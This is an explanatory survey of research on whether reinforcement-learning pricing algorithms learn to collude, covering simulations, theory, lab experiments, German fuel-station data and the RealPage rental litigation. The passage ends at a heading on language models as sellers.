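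To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers made one plant switch to maximising its immediate profit in three suspicious cases with binding line limits. In both low-demand cases, the other plants lowered their offers, the deviating plant's profit fell, and the offers later recovered. In the medium-demand case, none of this happened, and the deviating plant kept its gain. So the line limits and high demand that raised prices most did not reliably indicate where collusion occurred.

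The researchers also retrained the plants with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profit. In the two low-demand cases, the punishments disappeared, but the plants' normal offers did not systematically fall. Much of the high price in those cases must therefore have come from the bottlenecks, even though the plants had originally learned to punish.

The researchers chose the three cases because they looked suspicious, so finding collusion in two of them is little evidence of how common it is. The plants were also less independent during training than real rivals would be, because the part of each learner that evaluates its actions could use joint information about the market. Once trained, each plant made its offers using only its own history.

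### Faster learners

Even if the programs of Calvano and colleagues do collude, they may take too long to matter. If a seller changed its price once an hour, the 850,000 rounds they took to converge would last 97 years. Prices start to rise well before convergence, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first, but slow learning is still a serious objection to applying the result to real shops.

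Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a faster method called soft actor-critic in essentially the same two-seller market. It replaces Q-learning's table with two neural networks, an actor that picks prices and a critic that scores them. Q-learning learns nothing about a price of 1.82 by trying 1.78, but with a network, one observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. Soft actor-critic can choose any price within a range, learns from batches of past rounds, and explores less where it already predicts profits well.

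These sellers could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years of hourly prices, but learned punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable in only 36% of the simulations. In the others, the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so high prices could last for a while because the learner gained almost nothing by abandoning them. Frick's result weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn, but the faster learning was also much less reliable than slower learning. The result also comes from a very simple market, with two identical sellers, constant costs and no random changes in demand.

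### Algorithms against people

People collude tacitly too, so the programs make matters worse only if they do it more than the people they replace. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared them in a market simple enough for both. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, provided that it costs no more than 4. Sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Participants played three games, each time with new opponents, and every round had a 95% chance of being followed by another, which corresponds to the programs' discount factor of 0.95. The average market prices were:

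| Sellers in the market | People, first game | People, third game | Q-learning programs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

The programs clearly colluded more than people did when there were two sellers, but with three sellers this was true only until the people had some practice. The comparison slightly favors the programs because they had far more rounds to learn. People played games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, while the two-seller programs explored for so long that they were still setting prices almost entirely at random after a million rounds. However, doubling the number of games people played did not change either conclusion.

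Werner also had people compete against the best-performing program, with its learning switched off. The program charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and it charged 1 in almost every other case. Game theorists call this win-stay, lose-shift. It is a reward-punishment strategy in which the price war can end after one round.

In two-seller markets, one person facing one such program produced an average price of 2.61, close to the 2.48 for two people. In three-seller markets, replacing one of the people with a program appears to have lowered prices from 1.86 to 1.32, although the difference was only weakly significant. The two remaining people usually failed to make the matching moves that would have brought the program back to a price of 4. With two programs and one person, the price was 2.48.

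Some participants worked out how to exploit the rule. A person facing two programs can charge 3 while they charge 4, win all 60 customers and earn 180. In the next round everyone charges 1 and the person earns 20, after which the programs go back to 4. Repeating this earns an average of 100 a round, compared with 80 for always charging 4. Against a single program, the same strategy averages 105, which is less than the 120 from cooperating. Werner estimates that about 29% of participants used the strategy in both kinds of market, even though it reduced their earnings against a single program.

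### Joint gains without a joint objective

In the Q-learning experiments, a seller's update formula doesn't include its rival's profit, and the rival's prices matter only because they affect the seller's own profit. Two programs could still behave like one agent with a goal that neither has, as the actor and critic do in the analysis by Jørgensen and colleagues. But the pairs that Calvano and colleagues trained set prices close to the competitive level when the discount factor was 0.35, which gives future profits little weight. A single monopolist's price would not have changed with the discount factor.

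Calvano and colleagues also tested pairs of sellers with unequal costs, where one seller's product cost 0.5 to make and the other's cost 1. A monopolist owning both would shift sales towards the cheaper product, but the programs divided the gains in favour of the high-cost seller. Relative to what each would have earned under competition, the high-cost seller did about 27% better than its rival. This division left some of the possible joint profit unearned, and the index fell to 0.76. Separate firms that could not compensate each other might well settle on such a division, since the high-cost seller would have little reason to accept the monopolist's plan.

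The researchers also matched each trained program with a new partner from a different session, leaving learning on but stopping the random exploration. The index fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the cooperation had depended on what two particular programs had learned about each other. The index then rose to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time, as each program again revised its table using only its own profits.

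## Whether the algorithms' high prices are collusion or a by-product of learning

When Calvano and colleagues forced one of their trained pricing programs to cut its price, a price war followed, and they concluded that the programs collude. Critics reply that trial-and-error learning can produce high prices, and even apparent price wars, without any strategy of punishing price cuts. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept in *Algorithmic collusion* that this can happen. They call collusion spurious if a program has not discovered that cutting its price would be profitable, and genuine if a cut would be unprofitable because the rival would retaliate.

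### Too little exploration

A program can learn whether a price cut is profitable only by trying it often enough to get a reliable estimate. In 2020 Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggested that too little exploration was one cause of what they called seemingly collusive outcomes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes Abada and Lambin's experiments and later theoretical work by Abada and others, in which the programs reached high prices only when something limited their exploration. The programs also kept too little information about the past to threaten rivals, so punishment cannot explain their prices.

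Calvano and colleagues accept a similar explanation for one of the earliest experiments, Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 study. Its sellers explored less over time, probably tapering off too quickly to learn properly. But this explanation fits Calvano and colleagues' own results poorly. When they gave three sellers more time to explore, the collusion index rose, although it should have fallen if ignorance had been keeping prices up.

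### Learning only from the price charged

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared two versions of Q-learning. The ordinary version updates only the estimate for the price just charged. The other updates the estimates for all prices, using the profit each would have earned against the rival's actual price. The two sellers offered identical products, and the cheaper one got every sale. Neither remembered past prices, so neither could punish the other for a price cut. Prices could still end up close to the monopoly level with ordinary Q-learning, but could end up at the competitive level with the other version.

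Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain the difference with a market small enough to follow by hand. Two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.50 or 2.00. Customers buy 3 units minus the lower price, all from the cheaper seller, and split their purchases equally if the prices match. The profits are:

| | B charges 0.50 | B charges 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
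| **A charges 0.50** | 0.625 each | A earns 1.25, B earns 0 |
| **A charges 2.00** | A earns 0, B earns 1.25 | 1 each |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by charging 0.50 whatever the other charges, but both earn more if both charge 2.00 than if both charge 0.50.

Suppose each seller keeps one estimate per price and charges the price with the higher estimate, apart from occasional experiments. After each round it moves the estimate for the price it charged a tenth of the way towards the profit it earned. It ignores future profits and remembers nothing else. Both have been charging 2.00 when A experiments with 0.50:

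| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates for 0.50 and 2.00 | B's estimates for 0.50 and 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.980 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.007 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.969 and 1.000 | 0.891 and 0.900 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.969 and 1.000 | 0.891 and 0.910 |

A's experiment earns 1.25, so A raises its estimate for 0.50. B sold nothing in that round, so it lowers its estimate for 2.00. Both therefore charge 0.50 in round 2, earn only 0.625, and lower their estimates for 0.50. Neither has charged 2.00 against a rival charging 0.50 often enough to learn how bad that is, so both go back to 2.00. With these starting numbers, they go back in the same round. With others, one seller may go back first and earn nothing, in which case low prices last longer.

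Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each seller's profit depends on both prices. The estimate for 2.00 comes mostly from rounds in which both charged 2.00, and the estimate for 0.50 falls when both charge 0.50. An observer would see a price cut, a one-round price war and a return to high prices in the table above, although neither seller can remember the cut.

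The coupling disappears if the sellers also update their estimate for the price they did not charge. While both charge 0.50, each would calculate that 2.00 would have earned nothing. The estimate for 2.00 would fall towards 0, the estimate for 0.50 would settle at 0.625, and neither seller would go back to 2.00. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that such learners find the dominant strategy (the action that is best whatever the others do) if one exists and everybody keeps experimenting a little.

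More exploration also helps, but it can take a lot. In another of their examples, two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and which they then share equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual. If each player acts at random with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, lasting cooperation is possible only when

$$\varepsilon<1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

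For $g=1.8$ the limit is about 67%, while studies of Q-learning in games usually set exploration at 10% or less. The formula assumes that both players start with the same estimates. If they start with different estimates, the system is chaotic, though in simulations the players still cooperated about as often as predicted.

Using the same program can link sellers' prices even more directly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work by Hansen and others on two identical programs that use no randomness. The programs try the same prices at the same times, so neither ever has data on what it would gain by undercutting the other.

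### Telling genuine from spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues reply that Asker and colleagues' method of exploration misleads the sellers. Each seller started with far too high an estimate of the profit from every price, and always charged the price with the highest estimate. Each price it tried earned less than estimated, so it lowered that estimate and moved on to another price, until its estimates matched the profits it was actually earning. This method, called optimistic initialisation, works well for a single learner in a stable environment. But when there is a rival, a price tried early on may have done badly only because of what the rival happened to be charging.

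To test the explanation, Calvano and colleagues tried both kinds of exploration in a similar market, where the product cost 1 and customers would pay up to 2. They first removed the sellers' memory, which made punishment impossible. Sellers with optimistic estimates still charged well above cost, while those that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never ended more than one price step above that.

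The researchers then restored a one-round memory and varied the discount factor. When the discount factor was close to zero, future punishment could not matter to the sellers, yet the optimistic sellers again charged high prices, while the random explorers competed. The random explorers' prices rose only as the discount factor rose. Once these sellers were patient enough, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit, and when the researchers forced a seller to cut its price, the cut set off punishment. Forced cuts set off no punishment among optimistic sellers that had no memory or no patience.

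This is more consistent with the theory of coupling than it might seem. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, sellers with a low exploration rate can end up either competing or cooperating, depending on their starting estimates. Against a rival that prices at random in the two-price market, a seller earns 0.94 on average by charging 0.50 and only 0.50 by charging 2.00. A long period of random pricing therefore leaves both sellers favouring the low price by the time exploration fades, which is probably why the random explorers without memory competed.

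Removing the algorithms' memory or patience is a better test for spurious collusion than for genuine collusion. If high prices survive, punishment isn't needed to explain them. If they collapse, punishment is the most likely explanation, but not the only one. With 15 possible prices, removing a seller's memory shrinks its table from 225 rows to one, so it updates each estimate far more often. Prices might then fall partly because the seller learns better.

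Calvano and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can learn from prices it did not charge only if somebody supplies information about demand. Asker and colleagues even built in the expectation that rivals would price competitively. Genuine collusion still emerged where it was feasible, so better learning does not always restore competition.

Epivent and Lambin found that the original Q-learning sellers punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Calvano and colleagues reply that a trigger strategy does the same, so the collusion is still genuine, but they admit they are puzzled that the sellers learn to do this by trial and error. A program that dropped its price after anything unfamiliar would also behave this way, and it would be odd to call that a policy against price-cutting. Pai and colleagues conclude that economists are still far from agreeing on how to identify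 collusion among such learners.

### How often Q-learners find a collusive strategy

Random exploration, memory and patience may make genuine collusion possible, but in *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) dispute that Q-learners systematically reach it. They reduced the original market to two prices, the competitive 1.47 and the monopoly 1.93. A strategy then only needs to specify a price for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all, whereas with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits.

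With a discount factor of 0.95 and little exploration, three pairs of strategies are equilibria: both sellers always charge the low price, both use the trigger strategy, or both use win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that Werner's best program had learned. Only the last two involve punishment. In 1,000 simulations, 41% of the pairs ended at win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% at the trigger strategy and 3.6% at permanent low prices. The remaining 53% reached no equilibrium, so at least one seller could have done better with another strategy. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a substantial part of the high pricing came from strategies that were not collusive equilibria.

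Den Boer and colleagues take "systematically" to mean with probability one, a demanding standard. Sellers that chose strategies at random would reach one of the two collusive pairs less than 1% of the time, so chance can hardly explain the 43% share. That share fell to 1% when exploration faded a hundred times faster and rose to 54% when it faded ten times more slowly. Too little exploration can produce spurious collusion, but in this market it also kept sellers from learning genuine collusion.

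Den Boer and colleagues also found that forcing one seller to cut its price is a flawed test for collusion, because the response can look like a punishment even when undercutting would go unpunished. Suppose both sellers charge the high price except after a round in which seller A alone charged the low one. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. A loses money overall from the cut unless it is very impatient. Yet B could undercut A in every round and A would never respond. B would earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.338, so the high price lasts only because B has not discovered this.

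The original experiment was partly protected against such cases, because its sellers fell only 0.2% short of the best response on average, while B falls about 8% short here. That small shortfall is therefore at least as important as the price wars as evidence of genuine collusion.

Another objection is that firms may not gain anything from using the algorithms. The sellers took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, but with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds make up less than 0.1% of a seller's total discounted profit. During those 165 rounds, the sellers set prices almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, 0.280 a round against 0.223, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. If the available prices were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 22% less than competing.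 Training the algorithms beforehand might not help. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and others in which cooperation broke down outside the training environment.

### High prices without threats

Economists who take the stricter view of collusion usually expect sellers to compete if they optimise properly and make no threats. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that such sellers can still end up charging high prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains this result and others for general readers.

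In their main model, two sellers with no costs face one buyer per round, who takes the cheaper offer and pays at most 1. Prices are multiples of $1/k$. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is at most $2/k$, which is close to zero if the price list is fine. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. This is a program whose average profit ends up almost as high as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. If $u(p,q)$ is the profit from charging $p$ against a rival's $q$, then over $T$ rounds

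$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p_t,q_t)\;\ge\;\max_{p}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p,q_t)-\frac{r(T)}{T}$$

where the last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The other seller, the optimiser, may use any method that earns it at least as much as picking prices uniformly at random. The theorem states that both sellers then earn at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue, however fine the price list. The average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price too.

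Random pricing can keep prices high without either seller threatening the other. Suppose the optimiser draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1 in each round, whatever the learner does. A learner charging $p$ makes the sale with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so it settles at $p=1/2$, where its earnings are highest, and earns 1/4. The optimiser sells whenever it draws less than 1/2 and earns 1/8 on average. The buyer therefore pays 3/8 on average.

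The optimiser can do better with a more careful lottery. If prices are continuous, let its price exceed $p$ with probability $c/p$ for every $p$ from $c$ up to 1, and let it charge exactly 1 with the remaining probability $c$. The learner then earns about $c$ at any price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the lottery is enough to make it settle just below 1. The optimiser undercuts it except when it draws 1, and earns

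$$\int_{c}^{1}p\cdot\frac{c}{p^2}\,dp=c\ln\frac{1}{c}$$

This is largest at $c=1/e$, where each seller earns about 0.37 and the buyer pays about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found essentially the same values by computer for lists of up to 200 prices.

Such a lottery can also be part of an equilibrium. This holds when the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means that it could not have gained even by consistently replacing one of the prices it charged with another. Neither seller can then gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. If the optimiser always charged slightly less than the learner, it would win every sale for a while, but the learner would adapt and prices would fall. The learner's ordinary adjustment therefore helps deter undercutting, as a threat would, although its program contains no rule for punishing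 anyone.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to the word "collusion" because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit, and the learner only responds as well as it can to the demand it faces, as a competitive seller should. The argument follows the standard in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), which counts a seller as non-collusive if it approximately best responds to its competitive environment. The optimiser fails that standard because, when the learner charges 0.98, the optimiser could earn 0.97 in that round by charging 0.97, but its lottery earns only 0.37 on average.

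*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that an audit of both sellers would catch the optimiser, because prices cannot stay high if both meet the swap-regret standard. Hartline seems right about which seller is restraining itself, since both gain but only one gives up immediate profit to keep prices high.

Firms can also prolong high prices by choosing how fast their pricing programs learn. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two programs that gradually shift from a high price to a low one and are certain to end at the low one. Fast learning wins sales sooner, but it can also speed up the rival's shift to the low price. This happens when a seller gains more by matching a low-priced rival than by undercutting a high-priced one. In the paper's numerical example, matching gains a seller 2 and undercutting gains it 1, and a firm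 whose rival learns at speed 1 does best by learning at about 0.91. Some markets of this kind have an equilibrium in which both firms keep their learning speeds down, so high prices last longer. The programs respond only to their own immediate profits, so any strategic behavior comes from the firms.

### What turns on the answer

Buyers in the two-price market pay 2.00 instead of 0.50 whether the sellers have learned to punish or have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The difference matters for the law, because a ban on punishment strategies would not cover coupled learners or a seller that uses a fixed lottery. Hartline argues that regulators would have to act against both sellers that price naively and sellers that manipulate the market, and may struggle to tell them apart. For coupled learners, better information could be enough to prevent high prices. Banchio and Mantegazza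 show that a marketplace can uncouple the learners by telling each one what its other options would have earned.

That remedy also shows that coupled prices are weak evidence of a shared aim. A monopolist that owned both sellers would keep charging 2.00 even after learning exactly what each seller could gain by undercutting the other. The coupled sellers start to compete once they learn this, so their joint profit depends on their not having learned it. Genuine collusion is slightly better evidence of a shared aim, because the sellers' rules depend on each other, but a strategic equilibrium fully explains it.

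To tell collusion from a by-product of learning, researchers need access to the programs so they can remove the programs' memory, change how they learn, or compare their rules with the best response. Calvano and colleagues note that studies of real markets, such as German petrol stations, can show that prices rose after sellers adopted algorithms but typically cannot identify the mechanism.

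## Data from real markets where software sets prices

Researchers studying real markets usually see only the prices, but have found some evidence that pricing software raises them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after the stations apparently adopted such software, but only where they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

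### Working out which stations used software

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government database, which passes it on to websites and navigation systems. Regulators wanted to help drivers find cheap fuel, but the data also let pricing software track rivals' prices minute by minute. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used prices from 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018.

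According to the trade press, pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but there was no list of the stations that used it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted when a rival changed its price. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible break and kept the week with the strongest statistical evidence. They counted a station as an adopter if its breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other.

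This method picked out 3,323 stations, and more than half of their breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software was supposedly spreading. Stations that began changing prices more often went from about six changes a day to nine. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's coauthors, describes the published version, which uses four habits. That version drops the size of price changes, adds reactions to crude oil prices and local weather, and classes about 20% of stations as adopters.

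### The comparison and the results

A simple comparison of margins before and after adoption showed almost no effect. But even before 2017, adopters were in denser areas and faced more competition than other stations. A station might also buy software because its local market is changing, which would itself affect its margin.

To get around this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, the share of *other* stations in the same brand that had adopted. A brand that trains and subsidises its stations makes adoption more likely at all of them, whatever is happening in any one town. For every ten-point rise in that share, a station's own chance of having adopted rose by about 6.5 percentage points. The researchers then estimated the effect of the part of adoption that this share predicted.

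For postcodes with exactly two stations, the model was

$$y_{mt}=\alpha_m+\alpha_t+\beta_1 T^1_{mt}+\beta_2 T^2_{mt}+\varepsilon_{mt}$$

plus controls such as weather and local income. Here $y_{mt}$ is the average margin in market $m$ in month $t$, $\alpha_m$ absorbs permanent differences between markets, and $\alpha_t$ absorbs anything that affected the whole country that month. $T^1$ equals 1 if one station has adopted and $T^2$ equals 1 if both have, so $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure the two effects. The margin is the pump price minus tax and the regional wholesale price, and it averaged about 8.3 cents a litre. The 2021 estimates were:

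| Situation | Change in margin, cents per litre | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Adopter with at least one competitor | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Two-station market, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| Two-station market, both adopt | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

The researchers found no clear effect on isolated stations and concluded that the software raises margins by weakening competition. If it raised them simply by forecasting demand better, it should help stations with no rivals too. The table is only weak evidence for their conclusion, because the range for isolated stations includes the 0.9 cents that the others gained. The contrast between one adopter and two is more convincing.

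An increase of 3.2 cents is about 38% of the usual margin. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets ever had two adopters, which helps explain the wide range. The estimate has changed between versions but has always been an increase. It was 28% in the 2020 version, listed under Assad. Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, and about 15% for the average adopter, up from 9% in 2021.

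### Why the effect took a year

In the first six months after both stations had adopted, margins were 0.6 cents higher than they would otherwise have been. In the next six months they were 1.2 cents higher, and after a year 3.9 cents higher. Only the last figure is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level.

Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. Q-learning programs in simulations also took a long time before their profits rose. Changes in the stations' behaviour fit this explanation too. After both stations adopted the software, the chance that one followed the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they became no quicker to follow a price rise. In markets without software, the station that was usually more expensive was the cheaper one on about 10% of days, and this practically stopped after both stations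 adopted. A program could learn from experience that cutting its price wins very few customers if a rival matches every cut within five minutes.

However, the researchers had used quick reactions to rivals to identify adopters in the first place, so some of the increase results from their method. That does not explain why stations followed price cuts and not rises. Quick matching was already up by 6 points in the first six months, before margins had clearly risen, and was up by 23 points after a year. The software could have come with a matching rule that its makers or users later strengthened.

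The evidence for a delay is also weaker than it sounds. The 95% range for the effect after a year is roughly 0.4 to 7.4 cents, so a slow, steady rise from the first month fits the data about as well as no effect for a year followed by a jump. Most adopters switched in 2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the later estimates come mainly from early adopters, who may differ from the rest.

Even if the delay is real, people could have caused it. Assad and colleagues point out that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise their prices, and that a Canadian bread cartel and Australian petrol retailers were also slow to raise theirs. A manager who sees every price cut matched within minutes may gradually stop ordering cuts. Owners may also need months to trust new software to set prices on its own.

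Another problem with comparing German stations to Q-learning is that the stations change their prices too rarely. A station that changes its price nine times a day tries only about 3,300 prices in a year, far too few for the simulated programs to have settled. The researchers suggest that the long period of flat profits would last a year or more, but that estimate treats a round in the simulations as a few minutes.

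The delay is evidence that the programs weren't simply bad at competing. If they had been, margins should have been high at the start and perhaps fallen as the programs improved. But the rise in margins could still be an accident of how the programs learned, since prices also climbed to collusive levels over time among the short-sighted firms that Cho and Williams modelled.

### When one seller is faster than another

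Software can raise prices without learning to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023) found in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that online retailers with faster pricing technology react quickly to price changes by slower rivals. In their model, a difference in speed is enough to raise everyone's prices.

The two-seller market from the simulations shows how. If both sellers choose their prices at the same moment and compete, they charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. Now suppose that one can change its price only once a week, while the other has software that immediately finds its most profitable reply, $R(p)$, to any price $p$. The slow seller then chooses $p$ to maximise

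$$(p-1)\;q\big(p,\,R(p)\big)$$

where $q$ is its share of customers. If it lowers its price, the fast seller lowers its own too, so a cut wins fewer customers than it would against a rival whose price was fixed. The slow seller therefore does best at about 1.64, and the fast seller replies with about 1.55. They earn roughly 0.237 and 0.295, which gives a collusion index of 0.38.

Learned collusion in the simulations nearly disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave no weight to future profits. Here the index would stay at 0.38 even if neither seller gave any weight to future profits. The fast seller's program only has to maximise its immediate profit, which regulators would normally want a competitive seller to do.

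Assad and colleagues tested whether this explains the German results. If it did, a station without software should earn more after its rival adopts it, and they found no significant change. But Brown and MacKay also show that if *all* firms use fast automated rules, those rules can support collusive prices without traditional collusive strategies. This result fits the two-adopter markets fairly well. If software matches every price cut within minutes, cutting prices is pointless as soon as the software is switched on, whether or not it learned to match them.

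A rule written by people had already raised German petrol prices. In 2015 Shell promised its loyalty-card customers that each station would match the lowest price among its ten nearest rivals within 30 minutes. Two studies cited by Assad and colleagues found that average prices rose very quickly afterwards. This shows that price matching can weaken competition without a learning program. The guarantee does not explain the later effect of pricing software, because that effect remains when markets with Shell stations are excluded.

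### Repricing on Amazon and other online shops

Many Amazon sellers use repricing programs that follow simple rules. In a 2022 study, Musolff documented repricing patterns that Lee describes as consistent with tacit collusion. Such rules can keep prices up, for example, by repeatedly undercutting rivals and then resetting prices.

Suppose two sellers' programs take turns undercutting each other, so that the lowest price falls by 10 cents every 15 minutes until it reaches a floor of \$12. Both would then stay at \$12, but one seller sets its program to return to \$20 every midnight. The other program's rule is to charge 10 cents less than its rival, so it jumps to \$19.90 and the undercutting resumes. The price takes 20 hours to return to the floor, and the average lowest price over the day is a little over \$15.

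The result resembles the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's simulations, but there the programs learned when to jump back to a high price. In this example a human seller chose the midnight reset, perhaps hoping the rival would raise its price too, and neither program learns or punishes anything.

More recent data from online shops are mixed. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that heavier use of algorithms went with higher prices in markets where shoppers can easily search for alternatives, but with lower prices where searching is hard. The study's model, in which sellers' algorithms can collude on advertising as well as on price, predicted the lower prices.

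These are correlations, though, and the study had to guess which sellers were using an algorithm. It assumed that a seller used one if its prices moved closely with its competitors' prices. Two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler and change their prices by hand on the same day could pass that test.

### Rental software and shared data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Prosecutors said the software relied on nonpublic data from competing landlords. Such an arrangement is quite different from one in which two programs each watch public prices and learn separately.

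The leading price study, by Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), compared American apartment buildings with and without rent-setting software. Rents in buildings with the software rose more when demand was strong and fell more when it was weak, which is what better forecasting would produce. The study also estimated a model of demand for apartments, and found that rents were more consistent with landlords coordinating than with each maximising its own profit. This second finding depends heavily on the model, because rents look too high only when compared with the competitive rents it predicts.

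The court cases contain more dramatic figures. According to ProPublica, prosecutors described a landlord whose rents rose more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. We can conclude very little from this without knowing how much similar landlords raised their rents over the same months.

American courts have not decided whether the landlords colluded. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On October 15, 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth \$359,925,000 in total, according to the renters' lawyers (Hausfeld, *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software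 Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*), the court has not decided who is right.

The federal government brought a separate case and announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, and that ten states did not join. The court approved the settlement in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). It bars RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate rents and from training its models on active leases. Several states were still pressing their own claims in September 2026, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

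Clark and Ershov describe the general worry as a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier (the hub) without contacting one another. There is evidence from advertising that this can work. Decarolis and Rovigatti, cited by Assad and colleagues, found that when advertisers bid through common intermediaries in online auctions, they paid less and the platform selling the space earned less.

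If landlords follow recommendations from one program that has all their data, they are closely linked, and their rents can move together because one company designed the program that way. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether separate learning agents will learn to collude on their own. It also needs a different remedy, because a ban on nonpublic data can stop landlords from coordinating through a shared program but would not affect independent programs at German petrol stations, where the law makes every price public.

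The German study cannot distinguish between the two possibilities because nobody knows which software each station used. Two stations in the same town might have had the same supplier. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of pricing software. Researchers could then check whether margins rise as much when two rivals use different suppliers as when they share one. If so, margins can rise this way without a shared program.

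### What field data cannot show

Assad and colleagues could not establish which companies sold the software in Germany. A trade magazine reported that software from the Danish company a2i Systems was available there, and Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted it. But a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in the German market. The supplier's identity matters because a2i's published description of its program does not mention the deliberate experimentation that Q-learning depends on. A program that only predicts sales from past data and maximises its immediate profit would not be expected to learn a reward-punishment strategy.

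The instrument based on brands also has a weakness, because it is valid only if a brand's support for software affects margins solely by getting stations to use the software. If the same brands also told their stations to avoid price wars, or began to set prices at headquarters, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of those policies. Such a change might also produce the breaks in pricing habits that Assad and colleagues used to identify adopters. As a check, they used local broadband quality in place of brand behaviour and got similar, somewhat larger effects for individual stations. But their broadband data were too coarse to compare the two stations in one postcode, so they could not check the 38% result this way.

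A company can avoid both problems by testing its own software. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports field tests in which an online retailer compared a known algorithm with manual pricing. The algorithm did well enough, especially in large markets, that the company now uses it for most of its algorithmic pricing decisions in sales campaigns. The tests measured the retailer's own sales and profits, which can rise because an algorithm forecasts demand better or because it softens competition. Distinguishing the two would require data on how rivals responded.

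Managers also decide whether to use the software and whether to follow it. One supplier cited by Assad and colleagues says that 80–90% of station owners keep its program's default settings, which leaves 10–20% who change them. Some hotel software only recommends prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which letting people choose whether to use an algorithm and override it could reduce the rise in prices or even reverse it. High prices in real markets may therefore reflect managers' choices as much as what the programs learned.

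Researchers cannot remove the profit from high prices to see whether fuel stations would keep charging them. In German markets with two stations, average margins rose by over a third where both adopted pricing software, so the owners had good reason to keep using it, whatever caused the increase.

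## Language models as sellers in controlled markets

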